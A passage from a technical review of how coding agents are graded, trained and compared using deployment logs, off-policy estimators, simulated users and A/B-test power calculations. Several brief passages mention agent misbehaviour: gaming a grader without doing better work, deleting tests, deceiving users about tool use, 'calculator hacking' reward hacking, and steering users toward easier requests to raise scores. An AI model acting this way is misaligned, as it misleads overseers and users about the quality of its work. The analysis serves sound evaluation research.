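| Merge labels | 0.64 (merge) | 57.1% |
| Merge labels and rubrics | 0.58 (merge) | 72.1% |
| Survival labels | 0.65 (survival) | 63.6% |
| Rubrics, and whether all the code survived | 0.69 (survival) | 73.8% |
| Rubrics, and whether at least half survived | 0.54 (survival) | 72.1% |
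| Rubrics, and the exact share that survived | 0.51 (survival) | 45.6% |
| Random choice | 0.50 | 57.9% |

The clearest result is that a critic trained only on benchmark runs couldn't tell good real-world work from bad. This fits the evidence that maintainers reject much of the code that passes tests.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that survival is a better label than merging, because the critic trained on survival reached an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.58 for the one trained on merging. But they tested each critic only on its own kind of label, and on different segments (1,083 for survival and 1,547 for merging). Survival may be easier to predict from a transcript. Without rubrics, the AUCs are almost equal, at 0.65 for survival and 0.64 for merging. Testing every critic on both labels would be a fairer comparison.

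The 0.69 also depends heavily on the choice of loss, which defines what counts as an error in training. The three critics trained on survival and rubrics differ only in their loss, and their AUCs range from 0.51 to 0.69. If the test segments were independent, sampling error would be about 0.03 either way, too small to explain most of that range. But 0.69 is the best of the three results, so a fresh test would probably give a somewhat lower figure.

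Choosing runs with the best critic raised the pass rate by 15.9 points on the benchmark problems where the choice could change the result, or by about 4.7 points across all 500 problems. The critic with an AUC of 0.54 on real outcomes chose almost as well as the one with 0.69, so a critic's performance on this benchmark is a weak indication of how well it judges real work.

Part of the gain may come from the critic recognizing the stronger model's style and preferring it. When the best critic chose among four attempts by the same model, it gained only 3.9 points for Sonnet and 2.6 for Opus, compared with 14.8 when the four attempts came from the mixed pool. Comparing the critic with a rule that always picks the stronger model would show whether this explanation is right.

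Finally, the team used the critic to choose training data. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-Coder-30B on 3,673 segments each and tested them on SWE-bench.

| Training segments | Problems solved out of 500 |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 233 |
| Random | 231 |
| Highest-scoring according to the critic | 239 |
| All code survived to the merge | 252 |

Choosing training data with the critic gained 6 problems, and choosing it by actual survival gained 19. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores at this level is about 16 problems, but it is probably smaller here because the models attempted the same problems. If two models' results differed on 100 problems, the standard error would be about 10. A gain of 6 could then easily be chance, and a gain of 19 would be borderline significant. So there is some evidence that real outcomes can be used to select useful training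 data, but hardly any evidence yet that the critic can replace them.

### Learning from the next message

A grader can also use what happens right after each action. OpenClaw-RL, from a separate team (Wang and colleagues), gives a judge model the agent's action and the user message or tool result that follows it. The judge scores the action as good, bad or neutral. If the developer writes "you should have checked the file first", the judge scores the action as bad (−1) and extracts a hint, such as "check the file before editing it".

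The hint also provides a second training signal. The system adds it to the original request, and a copy of the same model recalculates the probability of each word of the answer and of likely alternatives. Suppose the agent began by editing the file, which it had given a probability of 50%. If the copy with the hint gives that choice 5%, training makes editing first less likely and opening the file more likely. Some of these differences in probability are extreme, so OpenClaw-RL limits how much any one word can change the model. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method for chat logs works similarly but shows the model the whole user message.

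The team tested this on three simulated users. A student wanted homework answers without bold text or numbered lists, a teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens (word fragments), and a teacher wanted phrases like "well done!" The table shows how many sessions the agent needed, on average, before its first reply satisfied the user three times in a row. The last row shows a rival approach that stores notes about the user.

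| Method | One model for all three users | A separate model for each |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Notes in memory (Mem0) | 14.5 | 15.1 |

Combining scores and hints clearly beat using either alone. But when each user had a separate model, the combination was no faster than keeping notes, which needs no training. All three preferences are easy to detect from the surface of a reply, so the experiment shows that the agent can quickly learn how a user likes replies to look, but not that it does better work.

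For longer tasks, the team added the average score for each step to the final result. After training, accuracy on competition mathematics with tools was 0.25, compared with 0.19 when training used the final result alone. For agents operating a computer screen, accuracy on tasks from the training set was 0.33, compared with 0.31. The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"*, which covers the paper's first version, reports a much larger improvement in mathematics, from 0.17 to 0.30. The gain changed so much between versions that its exact size may not be reliable.

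### Learning from the user's corrected version

*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the request and replaces the agent's answer with what the user ended up with, whereas relabelling keeps the agent's actions and changes the request. The system suggests code to programmers at Tencent Cloud as they type. It records the text before and after the cursor, waits until the programmer has moved on, and treats whatever is then between those two pieces of text as the right answer. A language model shortens this to a reasonable suggestion, and another filters out errors and passwords. The team then trains the completion model to produce the result.

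Over five months, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. A model can raise this figure by withholding low-confidence suggestions, and some of the training examples did teach it when to suggest nothing. But the model's share of all code written also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%, so withholding suggestions can't be the whole explanation. Among users outside the company, acceptance rose from 25.0% to 37.6%. Dong and colleagues present the internal figures as a monthly trend, not a randomized comparison, and they kept improving the system during those months, so other changes may have contributed.

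They also warn that a programmer's final code may be a quick hack. Extending the method to agents would be even harder, because a programmer fills a gap in the code within minutes, while the final version of the invoice fix may contain a week of other people's work. Somebody would have to decide which of those changes corrected the agent.

### What graders get wrong

The most basic check on a grader is to compare its judgements with people's. OpenHands' rubric labels come from o3, and the critic reproduced them with an average AUC of 0.78. This measures agreement between two models, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, not whether either is right. Agreement was highest on repeated actions (0.94) and lower on more subjective judgements, such as whether the agent had ignored an instruction (0.70).

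The effect of grading errors depends on their cause. Suppose half of all runs are good and the grader misjudges a random 20% of both good and bad runs. The gap between the average grades of good and bad runs shrinks from 100 points to 60, and the trainer needs about 2.8 times as many runs to learn the same thing. If the grader instead favors runs that end with a confident summary, more data won't correct the error.

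Knowing how a run ended can also distort the judgement of each step. Suppose an agent releases fixes without testing them, and nine out of ten cause no trouble. A grader that scores each release +1 if it went well and −1 if it didn't will give an average of +0.8, so training will encourage untested releases. But if one bad release does as much harm as 20 good ones do good, the average should be −1.1.

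When o3 grades a run, OpenHands shows it the user's next message, if there is one, but not whether the code was merged or survived. That message can reveal a fault that isn't visible in the transcript, but if the user is angry, it may also make the same actions look more careless. A trainer could measure the message's effect by having o3 grade a sample of runs with and without it. The grade without the message is the relevant one if the aim is to judge whether the agent acted sensibly on what it knew.

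The agent may also learn to produce work that the grader scores highly but that isn't good. Wang and colleagues used their critic to choose among finished attempts and select training data, which exploits its errors less than thousands of reinforcement-learning updates would. Even so, a bad critic did worse when it had more attempts to choose from. The critic trained to predict the exact share of surviving code picked a passing attempt 53.6% of the time from two, 47.5% from four and 45.6% from eight, because a larger set gave it more chances to find a failing attempt that looked good.

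Training on hints can go wrong in a similar way. In one OpenClaw-RL experiment where real results didn't constrain training enough, the agent's answers kept getting longer until half of them hit the length limit. That share was a fifth when the system limited the effect of each word. OpenClaw-RL also warns that users could deliberately teach an agent bad habits by giving it misleading corrections.

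A trainer can make the grader harder to exploit by hiding the agent's own explanations from it, as Claude Code's auto mode does, and by having people recheck a random sample of the highest-scoring runs. If the scores of those runs rise after each update but people don't approve a larger share of them, the agent is learning to satisfy the grader without doing better work.

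## Can logs show how a different agent would have done?

A grader can score what an agent did, but a company deciding whether to release a new version needs to know how that version would have handled the same requests. The log of the invoice bug shows that the old agent repaired a time-zone conversion and left the due dates wrong. The new agent might have found the right function or deleted a test, but we can't tell which from the log. Estimating how one policy would perform from logs produced by another is called off-policy evaluation.

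### When agents get different tasks

A company that already uses two agents can compare their logged results. Suppose developers gave agent A mostly documentation and agent B mostly new features.

| Agent | Documentation merged | Features merged | Everything merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 810 of 900 (90%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 860 of 1,000 (86%) |
| B | 95 of 100 (95%) | 495 of 900 (55%) | 590 of 1,000 (59%) |

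B is 5 points better at both kinds of task but 27 points worse overall, because it got most of the hard ones. The kind of task is a confounder here, since it affects both which agent gets the task and whether the result is merged. The usual correction applies the same mix of tasks to both agents:

adjusted rate = sum over kinds of task (share of that kind in the chosen mix × the agent's rate on that kind)

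With equal shares of documentation and features, A scores 70% and B 75%.

The correction works only if there are no unmeasured confounders, meaning that among tasks of the same recorded kind, the choice of agent is unrelated to how well the task would have gone. Suppose the log doesn't record the size of a feature. A worked on 80 large features and 20 small ones, and 45% of the large ones and 70% of the small ones were merged. B worked on 180 large features and 720 small ones, and 35% of the large ones and 60% of the small ones were merged. These figures produce the totals in the table, but A is 10 points better at features of either size, while the adjusted comparison still puts it 5 points behind.

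*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared agents within each kind of task, using 7,156 pull requests from AIDev that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on. The agents' workloads differed, with bug fixes making up 42% of Copilot's pull requests and 22% of Claude Code's. Maintainers merged 82% of documentation changes but 66% of new features.

Codex led Devin overall, by 78% to 62%. Devin led on changes to tests, by 65% to 60%, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for the study's 64 comparisons. On bug fixes, Codex led by 37 points. The kind of task therefore doesn't explain Codex's overall lead. Differences between projects might explain part of it, since Pinna and colleagues did not control for them or for users' expertise.

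Differences between users can confound a comparison of agents even when the tasks are identical. In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) give the example of a reader who likes concise prose, chooses a model known for it and rates its summaries more favorably. A developer who knows an agent well may also choose it more often and get better work out of it, and few logs record how well a developer knows an agent.

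### Reweighting the old agent's runs

A company can avoid this kind of confounding by using the old agent's randomness. If the log contains everything the agent saw, only chance decides which action it takes among runs with the same history. Importance sampling then estimates the new agent's results by giving more weight to runs in which the old agent happened to act as the new one would.

Suppose the old agent starts 20% of bug fixes by reproducing the bug and 80% by editing the code immediately. The new agent would start by reproducing the bug 60% of the time. The two agents behave identically after the first step.

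| First action | Logged runs | Successes | Weight | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the bug | 200 | 160 | 60% ÷ 20% = 3 | 480 |
| Edit immediately | 800 | 400 | 40% ÷ 80% = 0.5 | 200 |

The old agent succeeded in 56% of its 1,000 runs. The new agent's estimated success rate is 68%, although it hasn't attempted any tasks.

For longer runs, the weight is the probability that the new agent would have produced the whole run divided by the probability that the old one would. Each of these is a product of the agent's action probabilities and the probabilities of the tool results and user replies. After the same history and the same action, the tools and the user respond in the same way whichever agent is acting, so their probabilities cancel:

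weight of a run = product over its steps of (new agent's probability of the logged action ÷ old agent's probability of it)

Averaging weight × result over the logged runs gives an estimate that is correct on average. But each weight is a product of many ratios, so it can vary enormously. If an agent has two possible actions and the probability of one changes from 50% to 57%, the mean squared ratio is about 1.02. If every step has that value and the steps are independent, the mean squared weight of a run is 1.02 raised to the power of the number of steps. Dividing the number of logged runs by the mean squared weight gives the effective sample size, which is roughly how many of the new agent's own runs would be equally informative.

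| Steps in a run | Mean squared weight | Effective sample size of 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 9,800 |
| 60 | 3.3 | 3,000 |
| 200 | 52 | 190 |
| 1,000 | 400 million | Far below 1 |

With 1,000 steps, nearly all the weight belongs to runs so rare that the log probably contains none of them. The estimate will usually be close to zero and, on rare occasions, far too high. To keep the mean squared weight at 2, the probability at each step could change only from 50% to about 51.3%. An agent's actions are also made of many tokens, each with its own ratio. If an action has 200 tokens, a mean squared ratio of 1.02 for the whole action allows a mean squared ratio of only about 1.0001 per token.

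### Doubly robust and state-based estimators

Statisticians have found ways to rely less on these weights. A doubly robust estimator first trains a model to predict how actions turn out, and then uses the logged runs to correct its predictions:

estimate = average of [predicted result for the new agent + weight × (actual result − predicted result of the logged action)]

In the example, suppose the model predicts 70% success after reproducing the bug, when the true rate is 80%. It correctly predicts 50% after editing immediately. Its prediction for the new agent is then 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 50% = 62%. But the 200 logged runs that began by reproducing the bug succeeded 10 points more often than predicted. These runs are a fifth of the total and each has a weight of 3, so they add 0.2 × 3 × 10 = 6 points, which brings the estimate to 68% again.

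The estimate is correct on average if either the predictions or the action probabilities are right. It is less noisy when the predictions are good, because the weights multiply only the prediction errors. Jiang and Li (2016) extended the method from single choices to sequences in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*. But an error in predicting what follows the 200th action is still multiplied by a product of 200 ratios, so a long run needs very good predictions.

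*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018), by Qiang Liu and three co-authors, avoids the product. It estimates how much more often the new policy reaches each state than the old one does, and multiplies that by the ratio for a single action. This works well if different runs pass through the same states, as when a robot arm returns to the same position at the same speed. But a language model's next action can depend on the entire conversation so far. If the state is the entire conversation, hardly any two runs share a state after the first few steps, and the state ratio is the product of all the earlier action ratios.

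Someone would therefore have to find a compact summary of the state, such as which tests pass and which files have changed, that includes everything relevant to what happens next. This would be difficult for a software project.

Agent logs may also lack the old agent's probabilities. *OTROPE* (2026) points out that these are often unavailable when a model runs behind somebody else's API. A company that trains its own agent can record them, or recalculate them if it has kept the old version and its exact settings.

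Finally, the policies have to overlap, meaning the old agent must sometimes do whatever the new one would do. If the new agent can use a web browser and the old one couldn't, no logged run shows what happens after an agent opens a page.

In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested several estimators on agents that shop online, answer questions and do simulated household or science tasks. They made worse versions of each agent by replacing 25%, 50%, 75% or all of its actions with random ones. Each estimator ranked the versions using only logs from other agents. The researchers then measured how well each ranking correlated with the ranking from real runs, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

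| Estimator | Mean rank correlation over six comparisons |
|---|---|
| Importance sampling | −0.61 |
| Importance sampling, divided by the total weight | +0.48 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 |
| Prediction of results only (direct method) | −0.07 |
| Prediction of results only (fitted Q evaluation) | +0.10 |
| Simulated environment | +0.82 |

The weights spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude, even though the researchers gave the old agent's real probabilities to the estimators that needed them. They attribute some of the second row's apparent success to rounding errors.

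Their own method, in the last row, trains a model to predict how the environment will respond and lets the new agent act in this simulation. The method is promising, but five of the six comparisons involved only five versions, and one of those comparisons had a confidence interval from −0.91 to 1.00. Telling an agent from a half-random copy of itself is also much easier than choosing between two good versions. The tests used benchmarks, so they don't show how well any of the methods would predict real users' reactions.

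### Rerunning the new agent on old conversations

A company that can run the new agent can test it on situations from the old agent's logs, even if the old agent never happened to act as the new one would. OpenAI takes recorded ChatGPT conversations, deletes everything after a user's message and has the new model write the next reply. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts made this way with what happened after release, using about 1.3 million conversations.

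The forecasts covered 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as deceiving the user about tool use. Most were within a factor of 2 to 5 of the rate after release. When a rate changed by at least half, the forecast got the direction right 84% of the time. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned a form of reward hacking called calculator hacking. The forecast from the replays was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2.

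For GPT-5.4, a naive forecast of no change did about as well overall as replaying, because many rates hardly changed. In the 11 categories where rates did change, replaying beat the naive forecast in 8.

Williams and colleagues also separated two causes of error. To isolate faults in the replay setup, they had GPT-5.4 continue its own users' conversations and compared the results with production. To isolate the effect of using old conversations, they compared those replies with GPT-5.4's replies to users of the older GPT-5.2. The largest errors came mostly from the replay setup. With a perfect setup, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

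That is encouraging, because engineers can improve the setup. But the forecasts concern faults visible in a single reply, and a coding agent's success depends on the whole run. The company can have the new agent choose the 25th action after the old agent's first 24, but the new agent might never have got into that situation. To see how the new agent's run would end, the company has to let it start from the original code and finish the task. Then the developer's recorded messages may no longer make sense, for example if one asks the agent to undo a migration that the new agent never wrote.

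### Simulating the developer

*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) deals with this by building a simulated user from each recorded session. A language model reads the developer's messages, then lists what the developer wanted, what would satisfy them and what prompted each request. For the invoice bug, the list might include correct due dates, on the condition that invoices already sent stay unchanged. It might also include a new test, which the developer asks for only once the fix works. Other models review and revise the list.

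After each of the new agent's turns, the simulator:

1. judges the agent's work against the criteria and conditions on the list
2. updates which requests are satisfied, still waiting or no longer relevant
3. writes the next message in the developer's style.

Kim and colleagues tested the simulator on 89 recorded sessions, some of them from SWE-chat. They compared it with three other simulators, including SWE-Together, which chooses when to send the developer's recorded messages but keeps their content and order.

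The first test of fidelity was whether each simulator could reproduce a developer's message when given the real conversation up to that point. A language model scored how similar the simulated message was to the original in content and style, from 0 to 100. SWE-WhatIf scored 53.2 and SWE-Together 51.3. When the simulators wrote three messages in a row, the scores fell to 44.9 and 40.4, so errors seem to build up as a conversation goes on. The researchers then paraphrased the sessions to check that the simulators didn't depend on the exact wording. On these, SWE-WhatIf averaged 45.1 and SWE-Together 44.7.

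A simulator is meant to respond sensibly to a different agent, and replication can't show whether it does. The recordings don't include the developer's replies to a different agent, but they do show which actions the developer objected to. Kim and colleagues therefore told one agent to repeat those actions and another to avoid them. A faithful simulator should make the task easier for the agent that avoids them. The researchers scored each replay by the share of goals the agent met, adjusted for how many messages the simulated user had to send.

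With SWE-WhatIf, the agent that avoided the mistakes did better in 52 sessions and worse in 23, a win rate of 66% with ties counted as half. With the other three simulators, its win rate was between 51% and 56%, which could be chance. SWE-Together usually had no suitable message for an agent that left the recorded path, so it accepted the work or sent a message to continue. In 96% of its replays, it let the agent continue at least once where the real user had stepped in, compared with 6% for SWE-WhatIf. SWE-WhatIf's most common fault was generating requests the real user had never made, which happened in 52% of replays.

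The researchers also used the simulator to rank five models on 58 tasks. Its ranking agreed more closely with a ranking based on real users' sessions than SWE-Together's published ranking did (0.80 against 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement). But five models make only ten pairs, and the difference between the scores is due to the order of one pair. Sixteen developers read replays of their own sessions and said 49% of the simulated messages sounded like them, 38% partly did and 13% did not.

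The simulator can detect large differences in an agent's behavior, at least when an agent repeats a mistake that the developer had already complained about. It is less suited to finding new mistakes, because it accepts anything the developer didn't object to and ignores new behavior for which the recording has no evidence. Unlike most developers, it also reads every tool result. A stronger test would have some of the same developers repeat their tasks with a second agent, and compare their reactions with the simulator's.

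### Assigning requests at random

The most reliable way to find out how real users would respond to the new agent is to let some of them use it. If a company assigns an agent to each request at random, the assignment can't depend on the task, the user or anything else that might affect the result. In the example with unrecorded feature sizes, each agent would get about 130 large features and 370 small ones. A would have 63.5% of its features merged and B 53.5%, so the company would find A's 10-point advantage without knowing that size mattered.

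Random assignment also doesn't require action probabilities, a compact state or any overlap between the agents' behavior, because the new agent does the whole task itself and real people respond to what it did.

Arena, which ranks AI models using data from visitors to its website, assigns agents in this way. It randomly draws the main model for each session, then estimates how much each model improves the results compared with an even mix of models. Its first ranking of agents averaged five signals:

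- whether the user clicked approve or disapprove
- whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaints
- whether the agent successfully carried out corrections
- how quickly it recovered from its own failed commands
- whether it tried to use tools that don't exist.

In one week, the site recorded about 128,000 sessions.

Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't improve the signals, so a model can still score higher by getting satisfied users to click approve more often. Arena's visitors may also bring different work than a company's own customers do.

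If the company randomizes users rather than requests, a better agent can still be given harder tasks and look worse, as it can in ordinary logs. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example in which 100 users of each of two models ask for a routine email. Both models write a usable email 90% of the time, but the new model writes excellent ones more often, and users who get an excellent email ask for something harder next.

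| Second request | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 80 requests, 90% usable | 10 requests, 90% usable |
| Difficult | 10 requests, 30% usable | 80 requests, 70% usable |
| All | 83.3% usable | 72.2% usable |

Over both requests, the new model averages 81% and the old one 87%. On the old model's mix of second requests, the new model would have scored 87.8%, a gain of 4.4 points. But its own second requests were harder, which lowered its score by 15.6 points, for an observed net loss of 11.1. Conversely, Li notes, a model could raise its score by steering users toward easier requests.

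Choosing the model at random for each request would remove this difference, since a user who has just been impressed is equally likely to get either model next. But it would hide how each model changes what people ask for, which a company may want to know before it gives everyone the same model. Li recommends reporting both the mix of requests and the results for each kind of task.

Logs and replays are still useful alongside an experiment. In Jin and Syrgkanis's design, a small randomized experiment provides unbiased scores, from which a statistical model learns how users judge different outputs. Each candidate then answers a set of saved requests, and the model scores the answers. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that under their assumptions, the experiment and the replayed answers are enough to compare the candidates, while the ordinary log can only make the estimates more precise.

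They tested this on news summaries, measuring how far the recommended model fell short of the best one for each article on a scale from 0 to 1. With only 20 randomized outcomes, adding 2,000 logged ones reduced the average shortfall from 0.017 to 0.013. With 200 randomized outcomes, using those alone worked slightly better than any method that also used the log, and adding 20,000 logged outcomes made almost no difference. Both the logs and the experiments were simulated by sampling from one set of summaries scored by a language model. The proof covers only single replies, not agents that work with a user over many turns.

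A company that has run many experiments can also use their results to judge when it can skip a new one. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) compares changes in offline scores with the effects that similar changes had on real users, after correcting for noise in both. It uses this relationship to decide whether to release a change, drop it or test it on users. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) likewise checks offline measurements of conversational AI against later randomized results.

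## How much data does it take to detect that an agent has improved?

Random assignment makes a comparison between two agents fair, but chance still affects the result. Suppose a company gives 1,000 requests to each agent, and reviewers merge 70% of the old agent's pull requests and 71% of the new one's. If the two agents were equally good, about 6 in 10 such experiments would still show a gap at least that large in either direction, so the company has learned almost nothing about which agent is better.

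### Power and the minimum detectable effect

Statistical power is the chance that a test detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, derive a rule for how much data a comparison needs. It uses the usual standards, which allow a 5% chance of reporting a difference between equal agents and require an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For outcomes that are either yes or no, the steps are:

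1. If each group has n requests and the success rate is p, the gap between the groups has a standard error (its typical chance variation) of √(2p(1−p)/n).
2. The test reports a difference when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors.
3. For the observed gap to pass that threshold 80% of the time, the true gap has to be 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.8 in total.
4. Setting the true gap d equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives 15.7 × p(1−p)/d², which Kohavi and colleagues round up:

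n per group = 16 × p(1−p) / d²

Detecting a rise in the merge rate from 70% to 71% takes 16 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.01² = 33,600 pull requests in each group. Halving the effect quadruples that number.

The same rule can be rearranged to give the minimum detectable effect, the smallest effect that a given amount of data can reliably reveal, which is 4 × √(p(1−p)/n). If a firm's 50 developers open 5,000 pull requests a year with an agent, the firm can put 2,500 in each group and detect a change of about 3.7 points. It would probably miss a smaller improvement.

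The table applies the rule to several signals. The pushback and interruption rates are close to those in SWE-chat and Claude Code, and the other rates are round numbers for illustration.

| Signal | Starting rate | Change to detect | Needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | 70% of pull requests | 1 point | 33,600 pull requests |
| Good rating | 70% of ratings | 1 point | 33,600 ratings |
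| Pushback | 46% of turns | 1 point | 39,700 turns |
| Interruption | 5% of turns | 0.5 points | 30,400 turns |
| Revert | 2.5% of merged requests | 0.25 points | 62,400 merged requests |
| Monthly retention | 90% of customers | 0.2 points | 360,000 customers |

Ratings look as cheap as merges here, but at the 0.6% rating rate of Google's developers, 33,600 ratings would take 5.6 million turns.

Retention needs the most data because an agent's improvement changes it so little. Detecting a one-point change in retention would take only 14,400 customers per group, fewer than the same change in the merge rate. But a better agent may raise retention by only 0.2 points. A company would still want that gain, since a retention rate of 90.2% instead of 90% leaves 2.7% more customers after a year.

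### Twenty requests from one developer

The rule assumes that each outcome is independent of the others. Requests from the same developer aren't, because one developer may have a lenient reviewer and another may work on a difficult codebase. If the company assigns whole developers to one agent or the other, the number of requests it needs grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of requests per developer and r is the correlation between outcomes for the same developer. With 20 requests each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9. The merge comparison now needs about 97,000 pull requests per group, from roughly 4,900 developers.

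The company needs requests from more developers, because waiting for more from the same ones doesn't help much. At this correlation, 20 requests from one developer contain as much information as 6.9 independent ones, and 200 requests contain as much as 9.6.

*All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing* (Zhou, Lu and Shallah, 2023) shows that ignoring repeat visits by the same users can make a planned test much too small. In its worked example, the standard formula gives 1,440 sessions per group, but accounting for repeat visits raises the number to 3,986. In a real test at Apple, the correction lengthened the planned run from one week to four.

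Assigning each request at random avoids most of the problem, since every developer then contributes to both groups and differences between developers largely cancel.

### What wrong labels cost

Outcome labels also contain errors. Suppose a model uses developers' replies to label each task a success or failure, and it mislabels 30% of successes and 30% of failures. An agent that really succeeds on 70% of tasks will appear to succeed on 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30% = 58%. One that succeeds on 71% will appear to succeed on 58.4%, so a one-point improvement shows up as only 0.4 points.

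If each label is wrong with probability e, the measured gap is multiplied by 1 − 2e, and the data needed grow by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − 2e)². That is 1.6 times as much data at 10% error, 6.25 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%. In this example, the true figure at 30% is 7.25, because label errors also move the measured rate closer to 50%, which raises its variance. At 50% error the labels are random, and no amount of data is enough. SWE-chat's pushback classifier misclassified 21% of messages, which would roughly triple the data needed if its errors were equally common in both directions.

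The same arithmetic applies to training. Each update averages over a batch of trajectories, and each trajectory pushes the policy toward or away from the actions it contains. Random label errors multiply the average push by 1 − 2e but leave the variation between trajectories about as large. With 30% error, a batch therefore needs about 6.25 times as many trajectories to give as clear a direction as it would with correct labels. This helps explain why Jackson and colleagues find that training Composer on users' reactions takes large batches even when the data come from the current model. Differences between users and tasks add more noise.

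Unlike a test result, a single training update doesn't have to be statistically significant, because random errors in successive updates partly cancel while the small correct changes add up. But the company still has to test the trained agent for improvement before deciding whether to release it.

### Filling in missing ratings

Researchers can get more out of scarce ratings by combining them with predicted ones. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues did this on a website where people use OpenHands (*How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, 2025). After each stretch of work, the site asked the user to rate the agent from one to five stars. The study covered more than 36,000 sessions from 15,000 users, who rated 1,747 of those sessions, or about 5%.

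The researchers trained a model to predict a session's rating from 15 features, including the user's sentiment, the number of messages and whether the agent had pushed code to the shared repository. They then estimated average satisfaction with each version of the agent:

estimate = average rating + λ × (average prediction for unrated sessions − average prediction for rated sessions)

Suppose the rated sessions have an average rating of 4.1, and the model predicts an average of 4.0 for them and 3.8 for the unrated sessions. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 4.1 + 0.5 × (3.8 − 4.0) = 4.0. If the model's predictions are always half a star too low, the error cancels in the subtraction. The value of λ depends on how well the predictions track the ratings. If they don't track them at all, λ would be zero and the estimate would be the plain average of 4.1.

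Chen and colleagues compared versions of the agent by randomly assigning each new conversation to one of them. Each version received at least 150 ratings. The table shows the differences in satisfaction, in percent, with 95% intervals.

| Change to the agent | Ratings alone | Ratings and predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced by Claude Sonnet 4 | +3.9 (−4.0 to +11.8) | +5.0 (+2.0 to +8.1) |
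| Claude Sonnet 4 replaced by GPT-5 | −7.5 (−13.6 to −1.3) | −6.9 (−11.6 to −2.1) |
| Showing the user a plan | +5.3 (−0.3 to +10.9) | +3.1 (+1.4 to +4.9) |
| Changing when the agent summarizes its history | +3.2 (−4.7 to +11.0) | +5.8 (−1.6 to +13.2) |

The predictions narrowed the intervals by an average of about 40%, enough to make two more of the results significant. That is surprisingly large, given that the correlation between predicted and actual ratings was only 0.29 in tests on sessions the predictor hadn't seen. Predictions can reduce the variance of this kind of estimate by at most the square of the correlation. Here that is about 8%, which would narrow an interval by about 4%. Narrowing by 40% would take a correlation of about 0.8, and the 69% narrowing for showing a plan would take about 0.95.

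The model may have predicted some sessions much better than others, but probably not that much better. Alternatively, and this is only a guess, the intervals may have used predictions for rated sessions that the model had already seen in training, which would make the model look far more accurate than it is. Until someone resolves this, the ratings-only column is safer to rely on. In that column, only the preference for Claude Sonnet 4 over GPT-5 is clear.

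The method also assumes that rated and unrated sessions come from the same population. Chen and colleagues compared the two on all 15 features and found mostly small differences, although users who gave ratings tended to send more messages. This supports the assumption for the recorded features, but satisfied and dissatisfied users could still differ in how often they leave ratings.

Users' clear preference for Claude Sonnet 4 conflicts with the benchmarks. GPT-5 scored higher on six of the seven coding benchmarks the researchers examined. The researchers also sorted users' sessions into seven kinds of task that matched the benchmarks, and users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 on four of them. The largest conflict was in writing programs from scratch, where GPT-5 led by 19 points on the benchmark but trailed by 18% in users' ratings.

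Chen and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.18 between benchmark differences and rating differences across the seven kinds of task, compared with 0.66 for the two Claude models. Both estimates are very uncertain because each is based on only seven points, and some kinds of task had as few as 35 ratings. The 95% interval runs from about −0.8 to +0.7 for the first and from −0.2 to +0.9 for the second. The overall preference is better evidence that choosing a model by its benchmark scores can lead to the wrong choice.

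### Using what happened before the experiment

Much of the noise in a comparison comes from differences between users that existed before it began. CUPED (controlled experiment using pre-experiment data) removes part of this noise. Deng, Xu and colleagues, in *Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data*, introduced it at Bing, Microsoft's search engine. It adjusts each user's outcome by how unusual that user already was:

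adjusted outcome = outcome − θ × (user's earlier outcome − average earlier outcome)

Suppose that before the experiment, reviewers merged 90% of one developer's requests, compared with 70% for the average developer. If θ is 0.5, the company subtracts 10 points from that developer's result in the experiment. Random assignment gives both groups the same earlier average apart from chance, so the adjustment doesn't favor either agent. With the best choice of θ, the variance falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between earlier and later outcomes. At Bing it fell by about 50%, which implies a correlation of about 0.7 and lets a test reach the same power with half as many users.

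The method could be about as effective in the example with 20 pull requests per developer. If the company also has 20 earlier requests from each developer, and developers' underlying merge rates are stable, the correlation between the earlier and later averages is 0.69. This reduces the number of pull requests needed per group from about 97,000 to 51,000.

New users have no earlier outcomes to adjust for. If half the users in an experiment are new and the method halves the variance for the others, the overall variance falls by only a quarter. The reduction is even smaller when most users are new, as with a young product.

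CUPED is also weak for retention. Every customer who could leave this month was a customer last month, so last month's retention is the same for all of them and can't help predict who will leave. The company has to use other earlier records, such as how often people used the agent or how satisfied they seemed. But among Google's developers, earlier sentiment would reduce the variance by only about 2%. Records from during the experiment might predict retention better, but the agent may already have affected them, so adjusting for them could remove part of the effect the company wants to measure.

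### When the outcome is money

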